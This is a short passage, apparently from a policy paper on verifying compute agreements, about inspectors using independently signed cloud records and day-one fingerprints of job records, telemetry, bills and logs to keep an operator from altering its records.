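Some older records may happen to be independently protected. If AWS signed a tenant's digests in November, and AWS is not under suspicion, those digests are good evidence of when the tenant started its machines. A backup held by another company could serve the same purpose. Inspectors should look for such records early, before their holders delete them on schedule.

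Inspectors should collect fingerprints of all existing job records, telemetry, bills and network logs on the first day of an agreement, before they announce what they plan to examine. This would not reveal earlier changes, but it would stop the operator from adjusting its old records undetected to fit the inspectors' questions.
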